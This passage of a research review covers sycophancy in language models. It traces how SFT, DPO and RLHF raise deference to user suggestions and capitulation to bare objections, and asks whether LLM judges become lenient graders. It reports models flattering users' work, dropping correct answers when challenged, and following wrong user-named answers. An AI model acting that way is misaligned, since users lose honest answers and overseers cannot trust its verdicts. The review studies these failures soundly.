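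In OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues found that the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, by far the largest change between released checkpoints. But during SFT a model also learns to answer a request with a single letter, so the rise could come from greater deference, a better grasp of the format, or both.

The effects of some of Gupta and colleagues' cues may depend on post-training. When the prompt included a fake earlier answer from the assistant, OLMo 2's instruct model switched to that answer on 99% of flipped or resisted pairs. A base model hasn't been trained to play the assistant, so there is less reason to expect it to stay consistent with an answer attributed to the assistant. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that capitulation in a second turn mostly appears after post-training.

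### What the activations add

A model might register a suggestion internally without acting on it. To test this, Gupta and colleagues looked at activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. For each cue, they took the difference between a model's average activations on prompts where it flipped and on prompts where it resisted. They then tested whether this difference, used as a direction, could separate the two kinds of prompts in a dataset they had left out.

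In the instruct models, the average area under the curve was between 0.69 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. Subtracting the direction from the activations also recovered 7–20% of the answers that the cues had flipped, compared with less than 5% for a random direction. The direction therefore has some influence on the answer.

The base models flipped too rarely for the same analysis. Gupta and colleagues instead tested whether the base model's activations could be used to distinguish prompts on which the instruct model had flipped from those on which it had resisted. As a control, they repeated the test on the same questions without the cue, because the instruct model may simply flip on harder questions.

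For most cues, the base model's activations were barely more informative with the cue than without it. The exception was a user's suggestion, where the area was 0.70 with the suggestion and 0.54 without it. So even base models that hardly ever flipped carried some information about the suggestion, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that suggestions change base models' probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues say that post-training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold, but they use different baselines for base and instruct models. For base models, they subtract the result without the cue, while for instruct models they subtract only the result of a random direction. If guessing is the baseline for both, the signal from a user's suggestion is 0.20 in the base models and 0.33 in the instruct models, less than twice as large. The gap is much wider for the other cues.

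The test also depends on labels from the instruct model, so it shows whether the base model's activations predict which prompts will sway the instruct model, not whether those prompts would sway the base model. A base model could defer on a different set of questions and still score close to 0.5.

### From answering questions to grading

A judge's prompt always contains the answer being graded. If the bare-mention effect carries over to grading, seeing "3 hours 25 minutes" in response B would make a judge more likely to accept that as the journey time, even if nothing in the prompt says it is correct.

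This could make a judge more lenient without making it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge's evidence for an answer averages 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, and the judge accepts anything above 0. It accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. If reading an answer adds 0.5 to the evidence for it, whether it is right or wrong, those rates rise to 93% and 31%. Sensitivity (d') stays at 2, while the criterion (c) moves from 0 to −0.5.

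But the effect may be weaker when a model is grading. In Yao and colleagues' test, the prompt mentions a letter and the model produces a letter, whereas a judge that reads "3 hours 25 minutes" produces "correct" or "incorrect" and doesn't need to repeat the answer. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains both answers, so much of the effect should cancel out. The effect may matter most when a judge works out its own answer after reading the response, because it could reproduce the answer it has just read.

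An experimenter can measure deference by asking each checkpoint to solve the question twice, first without the response and then with the response in the prompt but no comment on it. The effect of reading the response is the change in log-odds between the checkpoint's own answer and the response's answer. The experimenter should measure this effect separately for right and wrong responses.

A wrong reference answer is a harder case, because the judge is instructed to rely on it. A judge that uses an incorrect answer key of 3 hours 25 minutes will grade both train responses wrongly, but only because it followed its instructions. People include an answer key because relying on it produces the right verdicts when the key is correct.

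The question-answering results suggest that post-trained judges of about 7 billion parameters or more would stick to their own answer more often than their base models when the answer key is wrong. They would also be harder to correct when the key is right and their own answer is wrong, as Yao and colleagues point out for answers in general. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, including an instruction to use the answer key. That could easily outweigh the tendency to stick to their own answer, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the base or post-trained model would follow a wrong key more often.

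No published study appears to have given both a base judge and its post-trained version a prompt containing a wrong reference answer or a wrong verdict. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the model had to agree or disagree with a wrong sum that someone had endorsed, but they reported no base models on it. The benchmark that Gupta and colleagues used includes a judging test, but it measures bias from the position of responses rather than from a stated answer. They left it out because it isn't multiple-choice.

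An experimenter could have the base and tuned checkpoints grade the same right and wrong responses under four prompts: one with no reference answer, one with a correct reference, one with a wrong reference, and one that mentions the same wrong answer without presenting it as the reference. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of trusting the reference from the effect of reading the wrong answer. Another prompt could attribute the wrong answer to a colleague without telling the model to rely on it, which would help separate deference from instruction following.

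Each prompt should end so that the base model continues with a verdict, and the experimenter should first check that its verdicts depend on the response. Otherwise, a base model that labels every response "incorrect" could appear resistant to any reference.

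## Softening or reversing a judgement to please the user

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several ways of telling users what they want to hear. The one closest to lenient grading is praising a text more because the user likes it, which researchers have measured in finished assistants. Studies that follow models through post-training measure whether a model drops a right answer when the user objects, which is less like grading. Post-training increases that behaviour in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the stage responsible differs between model lineages.

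### Feedback that follows the user's taste

Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 to comment on solutions to mathematics problems and on arguments and poems that models had written. The first request gave no opinion of the text, and later requests added a sentence saying that the user liked the text, had written it, disliked it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new set of comments was more positive than the first. The assistants gave warmer feedback when the user liked or had written the text, and harsher feedback when the user disliked it.

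The resulting score is the share of comments that became more positive when the user seemed to like the text, minus the same share when the user seemed to dislike it. It shows how far the user's opinion moves the feedback, but not how generous the feedback was to begin with. Suppose two judges decide whether to pass the same weak essays:

| User's opinion in the prompt | Essays passed by judge P | Essays passed by judge Q |
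|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| Likes the essay | 50% | 62% |
| Dislikes the essay | 5% | 58% |

The user's opinion moves judge P by 45 points and judge Q by only 4, but Q passes three times as many weak essays as P when the user states no opinion. A test that compares each judge with its own baseline would detect P's deference but miss Q's leniency.

Sharma and colleagues also tracked this score on the arguments while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning. The score rose, and so did how often the model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both behaviours were already present when reinforcement learning began, and the researchers conclude that pretraining and supervised training probably contributed. The measurements cover one proprietary model and begin after supervised training, so they can't show how the base model would have responded.

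The reward model used in that training didn't simply favour agreement. The researchers sampled up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the answers less likely to follow a user's mistaken belief or to repeat the mistake about the poem.

In 15,000 of the human choices used to train the reward model, matching the user's beliefs was among the best of 23 features at predicting which response people preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also tended to choose the more truthful response.

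### When the user objects

Yao and colleagues asked each model a multiple-choice question and replied to its answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply included no reason and no alternative answer. They counted how often a model dropped a correct answer, and compared answers that the models held about equally firmly.

On MMLU, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their answers. When each model's answers were split into fifths by firmness, the base models dropped almost none of their firmest fifth and at most 20% of every other fifth, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths. The Instruct versions dropped more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct dropped nearly all of them. They also dropped 6–52% of their firmest fifth, where only Mistral Instruct's rate was as low as the base models'.

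Yao and colleagues conclude that every post-trained checkpoint changes its answer after an objection more often than its base does. They had to leave out the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped replying with a letter after the objection. OLMo 2's three post-trained checkpoints therefore have no base to compare with, and the conclusion depends on three base models, too few to rule out chance. The base models also kept their answers less reliably on one of the other datasets, which had two-option questions.

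The base models may have kept their answers partly by copying. Mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it, and when a user objects without suggesting another answer, the only option anyone has proposed is the model's own. A base model could repeat that letter without weighing the objection. Post-trained models have the same letter in context and still switch answers, so post-training has changed something, but the base models' consistency isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

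The result changes when the user names another answer. After a model had answered, Yao and colleagues sent a second message saying "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option. Post-trained models switched to X on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they followed it on only 12–52%. The table shows how often models followed the user on the 20% of questions where their own answer was firmest.

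| Checkpoint | Firmest answers that changed to the user's |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 SFT, DPO and Instruct | All |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Mistral Instruct | Nearly all |
| Tülu 3 SFT, DPO and final | A third to three quarters, depending on the stage |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | About a quarter |
| Llama 3.1 base | About half |
| Mistral base | Almost none |

Base models can also give in when the user suggests a different answer. Llama 3.1's base model changed its answer on about half of the questions, regardless of how firm its original answer was. Qwen2.5 Instruct is an exception in the other direction, because it kept its firmest answers more often than its base model did. It kept most of those answers but switched to the user's alternative on nearly all of its least firm ones.

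Yao and colleagues call the usual pattern compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up its firm answers less readily than its weakly held ones. But models that change all or nearly all of their answers could still be weighing evidence. If a model favours its original answers by 2 to 12 in log-odds and the user's message shifts the log-odds by 15 the other way, every answer changes. Measuring the size of that shift would distinguish the two explanations, since both can produce the same share of changed answers.

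### Small base models that gave way

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on bare objections. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of the paper, base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare objection.

Model size may explain part of the difference, since Yao and colleagues' main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also point out that studies differ in how they test base models in conversation. Some use a chat template, and others have a second model judge free-form answers.

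A rate of one half is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that ignored its first reply and guessed again at random would change 75% of its right answers to four-option questions, even though it wasn't deferring to the user. Yao and colleagues' materials include a suitable control, a second message that only asks for the final answer. If a small base model changed as many answers after that message as after the objection, it would be unstable rather than sycophantic.

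Genadi and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model involved in giving way to the user. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. In Gemma 3, they compared the 32 heads whose activity best predicted sycophancy with the 32 whose activity predicted it worst. As the model wrote its second answer, the most predictive heads drew mostly on the later part of the conversation, while the least predictive drew on all of it more evenly. The researchers suggest that the most predictive heads pick up the user's disagreement. If they are right, an ordinary grading prompt would usually not trigger this mechanism, because it contains no disagreement.

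### Judging a rebuttal or receiving one

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how eight post-trained models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, respond to the same rebuttal in two roles. The model either has its own answer challenged by a user or compares two answers as an evaluator.

Each model answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets, reasoning step by step. The researchers then challenged each answer with a response from another model that had reached a different one. In the conversational version, a user sent this response as a follow-up message. In the evaluator version, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and judged which answer was more accurate.

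The models endorsed the challenge more often when it came from a user in conversation. Detailed reasoning made the challenge more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual remarks such as "The answer should be C" swayed the models more than formal requests to assess another answer, even when the remarks offered no justification.

A perfect evaluator would accept about half of the challenges, because Kim and Khashabi chose the pairs so that the model's first answer was right about half the time, and when it was wrong the challenge was always right. They therefore also define separate acceptance rates for cases where the first answer was right and cases where it was wrong.

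This is the closest evidence on whether capitulation carries over to grading, and it suggests that much of it doesn't. A judge is more vulnerable to capitulating when it has already given a grade and the author complains than when it compares two responses in one prompt. A system that allows appeals could therefore put the complaint and the original response into a new prompt.

The conversational and evaluator versions differ in more than the model's role, though. In conversation, the challenge always comes last, after the model's own reply. The evaluator version is a pairwise choice, so it can't show whether a judge would be too generous to both answers. All eight models were post-trained, so the results don't show whether the gap between the roles is smaller in base models or already present in them.

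### Which stage is responsible

The two studies that track capitulation through post-training appear to disagree. Yao and colleagues found that Tülu 3 capitulated most at the SFT checkpoint, while Blank and colleagues found that capitulation in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled at DPO. The table shows each study's results for a bare objection, with rates where reported.

| Lineage and study | Base → SFT | SFT → DPO | DPO → final |
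|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, Yao and colleagues | Rises | Falls | Stays below SFT |
| Tülu 3 8B, Blank and colleagues | Not tested | 11.4% → 7.0% | 7.0% → 5.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Yao and colleagues | Base unusable | Rises | Rises |
| Olmo 3 7B, Blank and colleagues | Not tested | 12.5% → 31.6% | 31.6% → 33.0% |

Both studies found that capitulation in Tülu 3, the only lineage they share, was highest after SFT and fell at DPO. Their results appear to conflict because the other lineages they tested were different.

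The two studies' rates aren't comparable in size. Yao and colleagues used one objection and tested each model on the questions it could answer. Blank and colleagues averaged over 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to claims that research proves the answer wrong. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 of their checkpoints answered correctly. Only 7.3% of the MMLU test questions met that condition, and they tended to be simple factual ones. Models probably change such answers less often, which would lower Blank and colleagues' rates. The direction of change within a lineage is comparable, because each study used the same method at every training stage.

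Only the Tülu 3 results show the effect of SFT on a base model, and there SFT accounts for the whole rise in capitulation. Preference training then lowered capitulation in one lineage and raised it in two others, so neither stage is the general cause.

The choice of objection also affects which training stage seems responsible. Blank and colleagues repeated their test with six objections that named a wrong answer. Olmo 3 then gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT, 96.7% after DPO and 94.5% in the final version. The rate was already near its maximum after SFT, so a study that used only these objections would have found no effect of DPO.

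### How neutral preference data can have this effect

Olmo 3's preference data produced this behaviour but contain almost no examples of it. Blank and colleagues found that only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations. A search of these found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and in those the user was asking for an update to an earlier response, not wrongly disputing a right answer.

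The preferred responses weren't more agreeable either. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when only one endorsed a true belief, so on the surface the preferences favored correcting the user.

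Blank and colleagues propose that DPO teaches a model whatever distinguishes the writers of the preferred responses from the writers of the rejected ones, including habits that no single pair displays. Two Qwen3 models wrote half of Olmo 3's preference pairs. The larger one, whose responses were preferred, capitulated 13.6% of the time, and the smaller one 0.6%.

One experiment used different pairs of models as writers across 15 DPO runs. The log ratio of the two writers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' capitulation rates.

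In another experiment, the researchers kept Tülu 3's prompts and SFT checkpoint and changed only the responses, which the two Qwen3 models wrote. Capitulation rose to 27.0%, whereas Tülu 3's official preference training had lowered it. This is the clearest evidence that the responses, rather than the prompts or the use of DPO, determined whether capitulation rose or fell.

They also tried six other ways of training on preferred and rejected responses, which gave rates between 32% and 45%. All were at or above DPO's rate, so the effect doesn't depend on the particular DPO formula. The 45% figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second replies contained no readable answer.

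The researchers used a method that traces a behaviour to the training pairs behind it, but removing up to 60,000 of the most strongly implicated pairs had little effect on capitulation. With random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs, the capitulation rate rose steadily with subset size, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. Both results suggest that the signal behind capitulation is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

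In the reversed-label control, preferring the small model's responses also cut accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%, and about a fifth of the answers no longer contained a readable letter. The resulting model had stopped responding to bare objections, but it hadn't become good at defending right answers, since it still followed the user 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong one.

The same design could test leniency. An experimenter could measure how many wrong answers each writer accepts when acting as a judge, train several students on neutral pairs from different writers, and check whether students of the more lenient writers are also more lenient. If they are, a developer could make a judge more lenient with preference data that contain no grading.

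### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward increases agreement with a user's false belief. They start from the standard aim of RLHF, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the starting model. The ideal solution is

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward),

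where β is the strength of optimisation. Many texts write exp(reward/β) instead, with β as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so their β = 0.5 is β = 2 here.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Agreeing responses get a reward of 1 and correcting responses get 0. With β = 1, the weight of agreeing responses becomes 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82, while the weight of correcting responses stays at 0.70. The model then agrees 0.82/1.52, or about 54%, of the time. With β = 2, the weight of agreeing responses is 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22, and agreement rises to about 76%.

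The effect of optimisation depends heavily on how often the starting model agrees with the user, and it is small when agreement is rare. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise this to 2.7% with β = 1 and 6.9% with β = 2.

Real rewards vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones, so in general agreement rises if the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for the agreeing responses. This means comparing average rewards when optimisation is weak, but a few very high rewards can decide the outcome when it is strong.

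For example, suppose correcting responses get a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing responses get −1 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, get 4. The average reward for agreeing is −0.75, so weak optimisation (β = 0.1) lowers agreement from 30% to 28.6%. Stronger optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 57% because the persuasive responses dominate. Training with a reward model that scores corrections higher on average can therefore still make an assistant more agreeable.

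The reward gap comes only from human comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. It depends on the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response, not on how often that response wins. Suppose people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward is higher on average for the correcting response.

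Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might lean toward agreement because they find supportive responses more pleasant or because they share the user's misconception. A shared misconception would be most likely when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses, so they conjecture that this practice produces more sycophantic models, though they haven't tested this.

They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that would stop agreement from rising, which is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. In the 30% example the penalty is 1, equal to the advantage that agreement had. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement during training, and they leave testing the penalty on a real model to future work.

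### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They added a user's wrong belief or a challenge to the model's answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

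They then split the prompts by the direction of this gap, sampled several ordinary responses to each, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theory predicts this, but the test is fairly easy to pass because a reward model that scores agreeing responses higher will tend to select them. It is not quite circular, since the researchers measured the gap on responses from a different model. An RLHF checkpoint also agreed with users more often than the SFT checkpoint they compared it with.

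Because the gap can go either way, the theory is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, in which optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Blank and colleagues' results are harder to explain, since capitulation rose even though Olmo 3's preference data didn't favour agreement. The formula could still hold, because DPO behaves as if it had a reward, and that implicit reward could favour capitulating because the writer of the preferred responses is more likely to capitulate. But this case contradicts the idea that the bias must come from raters who like agreement.

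### Grading with no user to please

Shapira and colleagues define agreement relative to a stance the prompt conveys. A prompt such as "Grade this answer from 0 to 9" conveys no stance, so their results on sycophancy don't apply to it directly.

The effect could still occur with such prompts in two ways. First, a judge might treat the answer as the opinion of a user who wants approval. If so, labelling the answer as the work of an absent student or another program should reduce the leniency.

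RLHF could also make a grader more lenient when there is no user to please. The formula holds for any behaviour, so "approves of a wrong answer" can replace "agrees with a false belief". Leniency would then grow if approving verdicts received higher rewards than critical ones on the same wrong answers. That might happen if raters preferred encouraging feedback to accurate criticism, and the reward model generalised from feedback to grades.

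There is some evidence that preferences learned from an assistant's replies can spread to quite different text. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) used prompts in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless request and a harmful one. The prompt stops just before the result, and the model predicts "heads" or "tails". Base models gave roughly even odds. Qwen2.5 14B Instruct gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave it only 54%.

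Standard post-training teaches a model to write the assistant's words, not the user's, so the preference had spread beyond the text the model was trained to write. It appeared at the DPO stage in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, but at no stage in Olmo 3 32B Think. Nguyen suggests that the preference data caused this difference, because the Instruct pairs compare chat responses and the Think pairs compare the quality of reasoning.

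The assistant writes the verdict, so a verdict is closer to ordinary training data than a coin flip is. But Nguyen measured a preference for harmless tasks, not for approval, and the result shows only that this kind of spread is possible.

Shapira and colleagues' method could test the missing step directly. An experimenter would write approving and rejecting verdicts, in the same style, on a set of wrong answers and score them with the reward model used to train the judge. One set of prompts would mention no user, and a second would say that the user likes the answer. If approval scores higher only in the second set, the theory predicts that the judge will defer to users but be no more lenient when no user is mentioned. If approval scores higher in both, preference training should make the judge more lenient in general, unless the starting model was already sure that the answers were wrong.
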